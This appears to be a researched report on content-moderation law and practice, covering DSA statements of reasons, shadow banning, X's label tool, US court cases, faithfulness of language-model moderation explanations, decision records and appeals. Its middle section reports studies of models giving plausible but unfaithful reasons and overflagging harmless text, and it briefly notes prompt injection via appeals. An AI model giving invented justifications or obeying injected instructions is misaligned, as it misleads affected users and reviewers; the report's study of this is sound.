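The Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, while national authorities supervise the rest (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). EU case law has not yet settled whether individuals can sue to enforce the Act, although the Amsterdam court applied Article 17 to Mekić's case.

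In August 2026, the Commission added Reddit to its list of the largest platforms. Reddit is a difficult case because volunteers do much of its moderation, and the DSA defines moderation as something the provider does. If a community's volunteers act independently of the company, their removals may fall outside Article 17. Many of the Reddit users in the earlier survey might therefore have had no right to a statement even in the EU.

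### The exemption for spam

Platforms owe no statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". Content must be deceptive, high-volume and commercial to be exempt, so the exemption is narrower than the ordinary meaning of spam. An account that posts a truthful advertisement 10,000 times is still entitled to a statement if the platform restricts it, because the advertisement isn't deceptive. So is an account that posts false war propaganda 10,000 times, because the propaganda isn't commercial, and an account that posts a single false advertisement, because one post isn't high-volume.

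The Russian disinformation network that Nicholas cited in defense of secrecy would probably be entitled to statements too, because its posts were political. Leerssen thinks lawmakers considered political speech too sensitive for secret restrictions. He is more surprised by the requirement that the content be deceptive, because platforms would have to check the truth of a huge number of ads.

The exemption depends on what the post is, regardless of what the platform believes. So the 200 real people whom the platform mistook for spam bots in the earlier example would still have a right to statements, though they would not receive any.

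Leerssen compares this with an older EU law, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, which gives business users a similar right to reasons. That law lets a platform withhold reasons if a business has repeatedly broken its terms. A platform can check for repeated breaches more easily than it can check whether an advertisement is true, but a broad reading of the exception could deny reasons to people who made honest mistakes. The DSA ignores an author's record, so a new account has the same rights as one with ten years of good conduct.

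He also criticises the DSA for requiring notice, explanation and appeal together. In some cases a full explanation would be too costly or would help people evade the rules, but a bare notice would still prevent a shadow ban. The DSA does not provide for notice alone. The phrase "reasonably possible" may let a platform withhold a score or a detection signal, but the platform must still give the facts behind its decision.

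Even so, Leerssen thinks the DSA is right to favour openness. The case for secrecy has rested mainly on platforms' untested claims about evasion, and a general duty to notify forces them to show publicly where they need an exception.

### Restrictions and ordinary ranking

Because Article 17 covers only measures against illegal or rule-breaking posts, it applies to demotion only if someone can distinguish demotion from ordinary ranking. Leerssen bases his distinction on Facebook's description of its news feed. Facebook first selects several hundred candidate posts for a user, scores them by the engagement it expects, and then runs "integrity processes" that check for problems such as clickbait and hate speech. Lowering a post's score in that last step is the kind of decision that should lead to a statement of reasons.

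Platforms can also suppress posts by changing how they calculate the engagement score. When Facebook introduced new reactions such as "Haha" and "Angry" in 2016, it gave them more weight than a "Like". It later found that "Angry" reactions were associated with disinformation and low-quality posts, and cut their weight to zero.

Suppose a "Like" was worth one point and an "Angry" reaction five. A post with 100 of each would have scored 600 before Facebook cut the value of "Angry" to zero, and 100 afterwards. Its author would have had no right to a statement, because Facebook had changed the formula for everyone. The author would have had that right if a misinformation classifier had cut the post's score from 600 to 100, even though the post might have lost just as many readers either way.

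Leerssen warns that this gives platforms a reason to move their most controversial measures into the part of the system that the law does not treat as moderation. He therefore wants regulators to examine ranking systems independently instead of relying on platforms' descriptions.

Articles 14 and 27 of the DSA also make this harder to hide. Article 14 requires platforms to state in their terms what restrictions they impose on posts, and Article 27 requires them to publish the main factors in their recommendations. If a platform demotes "borderline" posts under a policy in its terms, an author can argue that the demotion enforces those terms and therefore requires a statement of reasons. If the policy isn't in the terms, the platform may be breaking Article 14. Neither article requires platforms to tell an author what happened to a specific post.

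A platform should be able to tell an author whether it demoted a post, but it usually cannot say how many readers the author lost. Early views lead to later ones, so nobody knows how the post would have done without the demotion. Leerssen suggests that comparing an account's demoted posts with its other posts could give only a rough estimate. This is also a reason not to exempt small demotions, such as those that reduce reach by less than 1%, because nobody could reliably measure whether a demotion was below the threshold.

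Even if platforms complied fully, some authors would still suspect shadow banning, because audiences lose interest and platforms change their formulas. But authors would at least know that a sudden drop in their audience without a statement should have one of these other causes.

### Guidance and proposed changes in 2026

The Digital Omnibus, the main EU proposal to simplify digital law, would not change Article 17. MediaLaws' *digital omnibus legislative tracker*, updated in July 2026, lists the laws the proposal would amend, and the DSA is not among them. The proposal would repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, according to SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus*. Businesses would lose that regulation's separate right to reasons, though Leerssen notes that the DSA already covers most of the shadow bans that the regulation covers. The DSA may still be amended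 later, since Roschier's *Digital Omnibus*, a law firm's summary, reports that the Commission plans reviews between 2026 and 2029 that will include it.

In September 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). The guidelines warn that a recommender system's choice of what to show someone may count as an automated "decision" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), especially if it can have serious consequences. The GDPR gives people additional rights when software alone makes significant decisions about them. The warning concerns people who see recommendations, so it gives suppressed authors little direct help.

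On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of commitments by Meta legally binding. Meta has four months to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. An easier complaint form helps authors only if they know their posts have been restricted.

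### X's "Under the Hood" tool

In August 2026, X launched Under the Hood, a tool that shows users "labels applied to their account or posts that might limit visibility" (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). X also published the code that affects which posts appear in its "For You" timeline. Users can check the tool for labels and read the code to see how X treats a label in general.

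X has expanded the tool twice. At first it gave only aggregate data, so users could learn that some of their posts had a label but not which ones. In September X added information about restrictions it imposes to comply with local law. According to *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* (Hutchinson, 2026), users can see whether X withheld a post after a legal demand, and in which country. Since 30 October the tool has also listed the affected posts, but only for accounts whose share of affected posts meets a condition.

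The table compares the tool with Article 17.

| Article 17 | Under the Hood |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction | A label that "might" limit visibility, which leaves open whether it did |
| The countries covered | The country, for posts that X withheld after a legal demand |
| The facts, which include the post | A list of affected posts, if the account meets X's condition |
| The use of automation | A label alone does not reveal whether a person or a model applied it |
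| The rule, and why the post breaks it | A label can name a category but does not explain why the post belongs in it |
| Ways to challenge the decision | A label alone tells the user nothing about these |
| A statement by the date of the restriction | The user has to open the tool |

Article 17 has no equivalent of the condition on the list of posts, since it requires a statement for even a single restricted post. The Santa Clara Principles do call for the information about governments, while Article 17 leaves many cases involving governments to other rules.

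The tool is most useful to people who already suspect a restriction. With a complete list of labelled posts, Mekić could have found the post responsible within minutes instead of waiting three months for X to name it. The tool can also correct false suspicions, since a user whose views are falling but who has no labelled posts has reason to look for another cause. This depends on X labelling everything it restricts.

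The tool is much less useful to people who don't suspect anything. In September, X described it as showing labels from the prior month, so someone who checked it once every three months would miss about two-thirds of the labels. X could fix this by messaging users whenever it applies a label, since it already has the information and a way to contact them.

### Two notices for a photo of a mushroom

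In one reported case, a photo of a mushroom received a label for sexual content. Leerssen cites a similar mistake at Facebook, where a system took a pair of onions for something "overtly sexual". Such errors are easy to correct once the author knows about them, which makes the mushroom a good test of a notice. Both notices below are invented, as are the details of the photo and the rules. The first is inadequate:

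> Some of your recent content may not be eligible for recommendation because it doesn't follow our guidelines. We use technology and human review to keep our community safe. Our Help Centre has more information.

This notice does not identify the photo, and "may not be eligible" does not make clear whether the platform has restricted anything. "Our guidelines" could mean any of dozens of rules. The sentence about technology describes the company's general practice and leaves out who or what judged this photo. An author who had posted 30 photos that month would have to guess which one the notice was about, and could only reply that none of them broke any rule.

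An adequate notice could read:

> On 3 November 2026 we removed your photo "Found in the woods this morning" [link] from search results and stopped recommending it to people who don't follow you. This applies in all countries until you delete the photo or successfully appeal. Your followers can still see it. Our automated system found the photo and made this decision. Nobody reported the photo, and no person has reviewed it. The system classified the object in the centre as an exposed sexual organ. Section 4.2 of our terms ("Adult content") does not allow such images in search or recommendations. If this is a mistake, you can appeal for free within six months [link] and include an explanation. You can also take the decision to a certified dispute body [link] or to court.

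The author can now reply that the object is a mushroom. The notice contains every element in Article 17, but a spammer would learn little from it because it leaves out the score, the threshold and the features of the image that led to the mistake. Software could fill in nearly all of it from records the platform already needs to apply the restriction. The sentence about the object in the centre is harder to produce, because a simple classifier may return only "sexual content: 0.93". In that case, the notice should give that category without inventing a more detailed reason.

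Telling the author that no person has looked at the photo also helps, because it suggests a human reviewer might quickly see the mistake. The Oversight Board has advised Meta to tell users when it enforces its rules automatically.

### Objections under US free-speech law

In the US, opponents of such duties argue that a platform's decisions about what to show are speech. A newspaper chooses which letters to print, and a law that made it explain every rejection in detail might lead it to reject fewer letters or stop inviting them. On this view, a platform that had to justify millions of decisions might leave abusive posts up to avoid the trouble, and the government would have indirectly changed what the platform publishes.

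Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that tested this argument. The laws responded to complaints that large platforms suppressed conservative views. Both limited what platforms could remove or demote and required individual notices.

| | Texas (HB 20) | Florida (SB 7072) |
|---|---|---|
| What requires notice | Removing a post for breaking the platform's policy | Removing or restricting posts, shadow banning and banning users |
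| What the notice must say | The reason for the removal | A "thorough rationale", and a thorough explanation of any algorithm that flagged the post |
| Other duties | An appeal to the platform | Notice within seven days, with damages of up to $100,000 per claim for some violations |

Florida's law defined shadow banning as limiting a user's exposure by any means, whether a person or an algorithm decides, including measures that users would not readily notice. The Texas notice rule did not cover reduced reach, although the same law's ban on viewpoint discrimination did.

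Two federal appeals courts disagreed in 2022 over state laws requiring platforms to explain their moderation decisions. The Eleventh Circuit found Florida's duty to explain each decision probably unconstitutional. It noted that YouTube had removed more than a billion comments in one quarter, and that a platform could face enormous damages if a court found its explanations not thorough enough. It did not object to most of the law's more general disclosure duties, such as publishing moderation standards. The Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law, including its notice and appeal rules. It reasoned that the platforms already had similar processes for many posts and had not shown that extending them would hold back their own speech.

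The Supreme Court set aside both rulings in *Moody v. NetChoice* on 1 July 2024 because neither lower court had examined everything the laws covered, which might include services such as direct messaging. (NetChoice is a trade association whose members include Meta and Google.) The majority wrote that choosing and ordering posts for feeds such as Facebook's is expressive activity that the First Amendment protects. It told the lower courts to ask whether requiring individual explanations would "unduly burden" expression on each type of service, a test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising.

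The Court therefore left the constitutional question about individual notices open. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit sent the Texas case back to the trial court to develop the facts. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Samuel Alito had suggested that courts could look for evidence in the EU, where the largest platforms already have to explain their decisions, and examine whether this has held back their speech.

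The burden of giving notice depends heavily on what the law requires. If an automated notice cost a tenth of a cent, the invented platform described earlier could send all 1,395,000 for about $1,400, far less than the cost of reviewing appeals. Florida's law would have added the risk of a lawsuit over whether each explanation was thorough enough, and that risk gives a platform a much stronger reason to moderate less. Requiring only a short factual notice like the one about the mushroom, with no damages for imperfect wording, would be easier to defend.

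### Duties in the UK and China

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 gives users a right to complain but no general right to a notice. If "proactive technology", which includes many automated moderators, removes a user's post or makes it less likely to be seen, the platform must accept the user's complaint that it used the technology in a way its terms do not allow. Platforms must also describe in their terms the technology they use to comply with their safety duties. The largest services, however, must usually notify recognised news publishers and consider their response before taking action against their content.

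China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require platforms to give an explanation if an algorithm has a major effect on a user's rights and interests. Platforms must also provide a way to complain and state a time limit for responding. The rules do not specify how much reach an author must lose before the effect is "major". They also require platforms to stop the spread of information that the state prohibits. *Great Disappearance Acts* (Friedmann, 2026) examines how these rules and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a separate law from the DSA, apply to shadow banning. It concludes that both are only partial solutions and fall short on fairness, transparency and redress.

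## Whether a language model's explanation gives the real reason

A notice can contain everything Article 17 requires and still mislead the author about why the platform restricted the post. A language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any verdict, including a wrong one, and leave out what led to the verdict. Researchers check explanations by changing the post and running the model again, and platforms could do the same if they kept the right records.

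### Three meanings of "the reason"

When a notice gives "the reason" for a restriction, it may mean any of the following:

- the rule that the platform applied
- the deciding features, meaning the parts of the post that would have changed the decision if they had been different
- the generated explanation, meaning the text that the model wrote to justify its decision.

The automated moderator applied its adult-content rule to the mushroom photo, probably because of the mushroom's shape. A language model's explanation might have been that the photo "shows an exposed sexual organ".

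Users whose posts are suppressed are often given only a vague reference to the rule. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites research on the EU's public database which found that most statements of reasons merely cite a breach of the platform's terms. Even a precise citation does not show that the model applied the rule. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) points out that a model can score well on tests by relying on superficial cues. For example, a model that flags every slur will catch most posts that use slurs to express contempt, and it can cite the rule against contempt each time even though it detected only the slur.

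Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces readers and faithful if it gives the real reason for the decision. The two can differ because, according to a view that *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites, a model generates its explanation the same way as its verdict, without information about how it reached that verdict. It has learned from training what a good justification looks like, so it can write one even when the verdict is wrong.

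*Explain the Flag* (2026) examined a system that explains hate speech in English, French and Greek. When the system misclassified a text, its explanation could still be fluent, so users can't rely on clumsy writing as a sign of error. The explanation also tended to add details that supported the wrong verdict. Some explanations exaggerated how toxic the text was.

Asking the model to reason before it decides may not help. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) examined safety models that write out their reasoning first, and concluded that the verdict was already fixed before the reasoning began and the reasoning only restated it. The reasoning can also contradict the verdict. In an example from *SMARTER* (2025), a model generated an argument that a post met the definition of hate speech and then labelled the post "Normal".

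### The counterfactual test

A researcher can test an explanation by changing the feature it names, leaving everything else alone and running the model again. Suppose a model's explanation for flagging a post is that it contains a threat. If the model still flags the post after the researcher removes the threat, the threat was not necessary for the decision. The explanation is then at least incomplete, though it may be partly right, since the post could also contain a slur that was enough by itself.

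Researchers can also add a detail to a model's input and check whether its explanation mentions it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) illustrates this with a sentence about Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes a model's judgement of Jordan, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

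Some of the clearest figures come from medicine. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested systems that decide whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. When a system rejected a patient, the researchers edited the medical record so the stated reason no longer applied. A system built on GPT-4.1 changed its decision in only 65.0% of cases, and one built on GPT-5 in 59.5%.

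A clinician who checked a sample of the edits judged about 80% of them valid. Even if none of the faulty edits had changed a decision, the GPT-4.1 system would have changed its decision after only about 81% of the valid ones. In roughly a fifth of cases, then, its explanation left out something that was enough for a rejection.

Larger models seem to do better. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten models to edit a text just enough to change their own answer. The tasks were judging film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling in model size, the share of edits that changed the answer rose by 12 percentage points.

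Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to identify the key evidence before editing. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the evidence that people had marked, but fewer of them changed the answer. A platform that used a similar prompt to improve its notices could therefore make them more convincing but less accurate.

Explanations carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models tried to predict how a model would behave, with and without seeing its explanations. When they saw explanations from the best models, they corrected about a third of their wrong predictions. This helps someone who studies many of a system's decisions, but an author with one explanation of one decision can't tell whether it is accurate.

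### Tests on hate speech and toxicity

Moderation models show similar problems. Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, asked four models whether texts from five datasets were toxic, and why. They then asked each model whether its reasons were sufficient. More than 90% of the time, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, said its full list of reasons was sufficient. One smaller model said its reasons were sufficient for about 40–60% of the texts, but added more reasons at least 80% of the time.

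The models did worse when the researchers asked about each reason separately. Mothilal and colleagues argue that a model that calls a text toxic should accept each of its reasons as sufficient, because a single toxic element is enough. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best model averaged 0.36 and the other three 0.10 or less. This standard may be too strict for moderation, where a rule can require both a slur and contempt. The test also measures whether a model is consistent with its stated reasons, which doesn't show whether those reasons caused the verdict.

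Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, came closer to testing the cause. In September 2026 they gave four recent models sets of sentences that were identical except for the target group. One model, Hy4 Preview, labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" acceptable. Its explanation was that the sentence expressed "strong personal dislike" but had no dehumanising, violent or discriminatory content. It labelled the same sentence about trans people hate speech, although that version was no more dehumanising or violent. The stated reason therefore can't explain the difference, which came from changing the group.

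Hy4 missed 30 sentences when they were about women but caught them when they were about at least one other group. In 22 of these cases, the explanation for the miss was that the sentence was personal or did not target a group, while an explanation for the same sentence about another group cited that group's protected status. With an added definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic, the model still missed 27 sentences about women, and 20 of its explanations followed the same pattern.

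Some of the explanations Hy4 gave with the definition were accurate, though. The definition's list of groups did not include immigrants, and Hy4 missed 13 hateful sentences about them that it had caught before the list was added. It explained that immigrants were not on the list, which was the real reason, since adding the list was the only change.

The sentences came from a standard test set and were much simpler than most posts. Wang and Song sorted the explanations by searching for set phrases, and all four models came from Chinese providers. But each model had a balanced accuracy above 95%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. *ConsisGuard* (2026) reports that most research on safety models that explain themselves still evaluates them mainly by their final decisions.

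Improving the policy text can also change a model's explanations more than its decisions. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory language to their prompts, the models began to use words from the definitions to explain both verdicts. "Reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most distinctive terms in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. An author who received such an explanation might think the model had carefully applied the definition, when it may only have repeated it.

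### Different verdicts on the same post

Sometimes the real reason for a restriction lies outside the post. In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained the same toxicity classifier 40 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, a number that sets some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a leading public model.

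Verdicts on 34.2% of the test texts differed between at least two of the 35 versions. Any two versions disagreed on 8.3% of the texts on average, so a platform that replaced one model with an equally good one would change about one verdict in 12. The share should be lower for ordinary posts because the researchers chose difficult texts, but the versions also disagreed on some texts on which all the human annotators had agreed.

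If a post would have stayed up with a different random seed, the seed is part of the reason for the restriction. An explanation based on the post's text would omit the seed.

Commercial systems also differ in how they judge the same sentences. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven of them identical sentences. Each sentence combined the word "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, sometimes followed by a call for hostility or harm. The Annenberg School for Communication, where both researchers work, reports that the systems were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about groups defined by education, interests or class.

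Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's moderation decisions, at least for small models. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, flagged 97% of the harmless texts in one benchmark. Rewording the policy cut this to 49%. Swapping the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" cut it to 33%, although the letters have nothing to do with moderation. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stayed between 16% and 24% across these changes.

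Newer models look much steadier in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), which used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. When the researchers gave a model more or less of Bluesky's policy, 95–96% of its verdicts stayed the same. But most posts are harmless under any version of a policy, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. If a model flags 80 of 1,000 posts under a short policy and only 40 of those 80 under a detailed one, 96% of its verdicts are unchanged, but half of the posts it first flagged get a different result.

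Majumdar and colleagues also asked models which rules supported their verdicts. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cited similar rules when they agreed and different ones when they disagreed. When Gemma called a post rude and Qwen called it safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. Two of the researchers compared the models' decisions in these disputes and often disagreed with each other about which model was right. Such an explanation can help a post's author even if it isn't the model's real reason, because it shows which clause to argue about.

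### A post that quotes a slur

Moderation systems may flag people who quote hate speech to condemn it because the systems can't distinguish using a word from mentioning it, according to *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024). Recent models still make this mistake. In Wang and Song's test, MiniMax M3.1 Flash misjudged 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech to challenge it. Its explanations described the words as quoted but still treated them as objectionable. The model was at least 90% confident in 84% of all its mistakes, so its confidence was not a useful warning.

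Suppose a platform bans the use of slurs to express contempt for a group but allows people to quote a slur to condemn it. A user writes: "A man on the tram called my neighbour a [slur] today. Nobody should have to put up with that." A language model classifies the post as a violation, and the platform stops recommending it. The generated explanation reads: "The post uses a slur to express contempt for an ethnic group."

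This explanation names two features, the slur and the contempt. A reviewer can test each with one edit, running every version ten times in case the verdict varies. The results here are invented:

| Version | Times the model flags it |
|---|---|
| Original post | 10 of 10 |
| Edit 1: "an ethnic slur" replaces the slur itself | 0 of 10 |
| Edit 2: the slur stays, and the user adds "I'm repeating it only to show how vile it was" | 10 of 10 |

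The first edit confirms that the word mattered. The second makes the user's disapproval even clearer without changing the verdict, which casts doubt on the claim about contempt. The test cannot show whether the model ignored the user's attitude or misread it both times, but this makes little difference to the user because the model was wrong either way.

The user could then argue: "Your rule allows people to quote a slur to condemn it. I quoted someone else and condemned him in the next sentence. Your model flagged the word regardless of what I said about it, so a person should judge whether I expressed contempt."

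If the second edit had cleared the post, the user's attitude would have affected the model's decision, and the user could argue that the original post already made that attitude clear enough. If the first edit had not cleared the post, something other than the slur would have been enough to get it suppressed, and the platform should identify that cause before expecting the user to respond.

The platform has to run this test because users have no access to the model. Users could post edited versions, but they might face more restrictions, and they would again have to guess from their view counts whether each version was suppressed.

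### Records needed to reconstruct a decision

A reviewer can run the test properly only if the platform can first reproduce the original decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes the difficulty for automated trading. An auditor who repeats a decision and gets a different answer can't tell whether the cause is random variation, a new version of the model or a changed input, unless someone recorded the model's version and settings. A moderation platform would need these records:

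| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and its settings, including how much randomness they allow |
| Policy text | The whole prompt, word for word, as it stood that day |
| Input | The post as the model received it, with any images, earlier messages or account details |
| Output | The verdict, any score and any explanation, as the model first produced them |
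| Threshold | The score at which the platform acted |
| Action | The restriction, its start and end, and any person who approved or changed it |

Asking the model months later why it flagged a post is no substitute for a record made at the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes repeating a decision with the same recorded inputs from asking a model to invent a reason afterwards. The platform also shouldn't be able to rewrite the records once a dispute begins. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for chronological, tamper-evident records, in which any later change leaves a trace.

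Text records take up little storage. If each record took 10 kilobytes, the invented platform could store all 1,395,000 restrictions in about 14 gigabytes. It should save each version of its policy once and refer to it by number, since Majumdar and colleagues count more than 26,000 words in Meta's policy alone. Images and video take up far more space. Keeping old models working may be even harder, especially if the platform rents a model that its developer later withdraws.

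Privacy is a more serious problem. The platform would keep copies of posts that users had deleted, some of them about health, sex or politics, along with other people's messages from the same conversation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests redacting personal data or restricting access to it. Restricting access is better, because redacting a name or a mention of an ethnic group may change the verdict and spoil the test. The platform could also delete each record once the deadlines for appeals and outside review have passed.

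The records would also be useful to spammers. Anyone who had the prompt, the threshold and a copy of the model could privately test thousands of posts until one passed. Even the result of a single edit reveals which word to replace. That does little harm when the user was condemning a slur, but it would help someone selling fake medicines. A platform could give users the rule and the deciding feature, and show the full record only to reviewers bound to keep it confidential, much as the Amsterdam appeal judges read X's unredacted notes.

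## How appeals inside the platform work and fail

An author who knows about a restriction can ask the platform to reconsider it. In the EU, most platforms must accept these appeals free of charge for at least six months and may not let software alone decide them. Most mistakes can still go uncorrected, because many authors never appeal and the second review may repeat the first review's error.

### From submission to restored reach

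Suppose a platform has left the mushroom photo out of search and recommendations, and the photographer appeals.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the form | The author follows a link in the notice | There was no notice, so there is no link |
| Admission | The platform checks that the appeal is in time and not a repeat | Software rejects a valid appeal |
| Argument | The author explains that the object is a mushroom | The form has a button but no room for an explanation |
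| Queue | The platform decides which appeals come first | The appeal waits until nobody is looking for the photo |
| Review | Someone examines the photo and the explanation | The reviewer makes the same mistake as the classifier |
| Reply | The platform gives its decision and its reasons | The author gets a stock refusal, or nothing |
| Restoration | The photo returns to search and recommendations | A penalty on the account remains, or the classifier flags the photo again |

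According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, a customised appeal link in the notice identifies the decision the user is challenging, so staff don't have to work it out from an email. Some platforms also have a page where users can see their penalties and appeal them. Neither helps when the platform never disclosed the restriction.

A one-click appeal is easy to file, but it gives the reviewer no information that the first decision-maker lacked. TSPA warns that a review which closely copies the original process is likely to repeat its errors. But if reviewers apply a different standard, the platform may restore a post and then restrict it again. A platform could prevent this by recording that a person has cleared the post and making its classifier skip it.

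The rules may also change while an appeal is waiting. TSPA notes that reviewers can apply the current policy, which avoids having to train them in old versions. This helps an author if the platform has relaxed the rule. If the platform has tightened it, an author whose post broke no rule when it was published could lose the appeal, and any penalty on the account might stay.

Lifting a restriction on a post does not recover the views it has already lost. Suppose a post would normally get 10,000 views, 9,000 of them in the first five days. If a platform halves the post's reach and reverses that decision on appeal after five days, the author has already lost 4,500 views, and the post returns to full reach only for the last 1,000. For a demoted post, the speed of the review can therefore matter as much as its accuracy.

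### What Article 20 requires

Article 20 of the DSA, in the Council of the EU's official text, requires platforms to run an internal complaint system that users can access electronically and free of charge. Users can challenge decisions about:

- removing a post, blocking access to it or restricting its visibility
- suspending or ending all or part of the service
- suspending or closing an account
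- restricting a user's ability to earn money from posts.

Authors can use Article 20 only if the platform acted because it considered their post illegal or contrary to its terms, so they cannot use it to challenge ordinary ranking. The same condition applies to the statement of reasons. People who reported a post that the platform left alone can also appeal, so an appeal can lead to a new restriction as well as lift an old one.

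The six months start on the day the platform informs the user. If a platform demoted a post on 1 January and told its author on 1 May, the author could complain until at least 1 November. The deadline therefore cannot pass before the author is notified, but the right to complain is of no use until then.

Platforms must make the system easy to use and let users submit precise complaints with supporting evidence. If a complaint gives sufficient grounds, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". It must also send the user a reasoned decision and say that they can go to a dispute body. Article 20 sets no deadline in days, so a user who has waited three weeks can't cite a missed deadline.

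Small companies are exempt from Article 20, so a small company's forum does not have to run an appeal system, but it must still give an author a statement of reasons under Article 17.

### What human supervision must involve

Under Article 20(6), "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not rely on automated means alone. The article does not define supervision, but the more natural reading is that a person must contribute to every decision. A platform might argue that a language model can decide each complaint as long as staff write its instructions and check samples of its work. That fits the word "supervision", but a refusal that no person looked at would still rest on automated means alone.

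Human review could still be worthless if reviewers approve a model's recommendations too quickly. On the hypothetical platform, spending five minutes on each appeal would take about 5,800 hours, while approving a model's recommendation after 20 seconds on each would take about 390. A platform that chose the quicker method could truthfully report that a person had approved every decision.

To catch a model's mistakes, a reviewer needs to see the post, its context and the author's argument, and to have the time and authority to reverse the decision. "Appropriately qualified" should also mean the reviewer understands the language and the rule. Hiding the model's verdict and explanation until the reviewer has formed an opinion would help.

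Platforms and regulators could test whether the supervision works by seeding the ordinary queue with 100 restrictions that experts have identified as mistakes and counting how many the reviewers reverse. The overall reversal rate is a cruder check. About 35% of the invented platform's restrictions are mistakes, so if mistaken and correct restrictions were equally likely to be appealed, careful reviewers would reverse roughly a third of the appealed restrictions. A rate near zero would suggest that reviewers were approving whatever the model recommended.

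Language models can still help with appeals by, for example, translating posts or finding the relevant clause. Unlike an older classifier, a model can also consider the author's written argument. But this makes prompt injection possible, since a spammer could write an appeal that contains a hidden instruction to restore the post.

TSPA gives two reasons for caution about automating appeals. Appeals are a safety net for errors made elsewhere, and there are fewer of them to use as training data. Platforms therefore often use automation only to prioritize appeals, decide cases that have little effect on users and reject appeals from people who have abused the system. In the EU, Article 23 of the DSA requires platforms to stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, but only for a reasonable period and after a warning and a case-by-case assessment.

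The argument for a human decision is weakest when the model would grant the author's appeal. If a second model recognises the mushroom, waiting for a person only prolongs the restriction. Article 20(6) makes no exception for such cases, although reviewers would have more time for the harder ones if models could grant appeals and people handled possible refusals.

### Do appeals make moderation feel fairer?

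Offering an appeal does not by itself make a decision more acceptable. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) compared several forms of appeal with no appeal in a large online experiment. None of the designs made people see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

The experiment was a hard test for appeals because, as *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) points out, participants responded to hypothetical scenarios and nothing they wrote could change the unfavourable result. People who win a real appeal may feel differently. The finding is better evidence that platforms can't gain trust from an appeal form that changes nothing than that they can't gain it from appeals at all. It also doesn't show how many errors each design would correct, which matters more to a wrongly suppressed author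 than how the process feels.

Many participants asked for a human review, and many did not know what to say or how to persuade a moderator. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people contested the decision, the aims of moderation, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. A reviewer looking at a single post can respond only to objections about the decision.

A structured form that lists what the reviewer will consider could help people who don't know what to write. A specific notice also helps such people, because the photographer who learns that the system flagged a sexual organ knows exactly what to deny. In *Contestability For Content Moderation*, Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021) asked users to design a better appeal process, and the users' proposals centred on representation, communication and compassion.

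### Making appeals harder on Reddit

Reviewers have limited time, and some appeals are abusive or hopeless. Atreja and colleagues tested whether a longer appeal process could filter these out. Their system, AppealMod, handled appeals of bans from r/pics, a Reddit community with over 29 million members whose volunteer moderators decide appeals.

From April to August 2022, the researchers randomly divided 880 banned users who appealed into two groups. One group's appeals went straight to the moderators. A bot sent each user in the other group a form and hid their messages from the moderators until they completed it. Users had to describe what they had done, say how they would behave in future and restate the rule they had broken in their own words. They also had to judge which of five comments the community should allow.

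| | Ordinary appeal | Appeal with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals that reached moderators | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

The form left moderators with 70% fewer appeals to review, and they granted almost as many as before. Users whose first message resembled successful appeals from the previous year were more likely to finish the form. Those who finished took a median of just under five minutes.

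The experiment was too small to show that the form did no harm. Moderators granted 11% of ordinary appeals and 9.5% of those in the form group. With groups of this size, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 5.5 percentage points, which would halve the success rate, to a rise of about 2.5 points.

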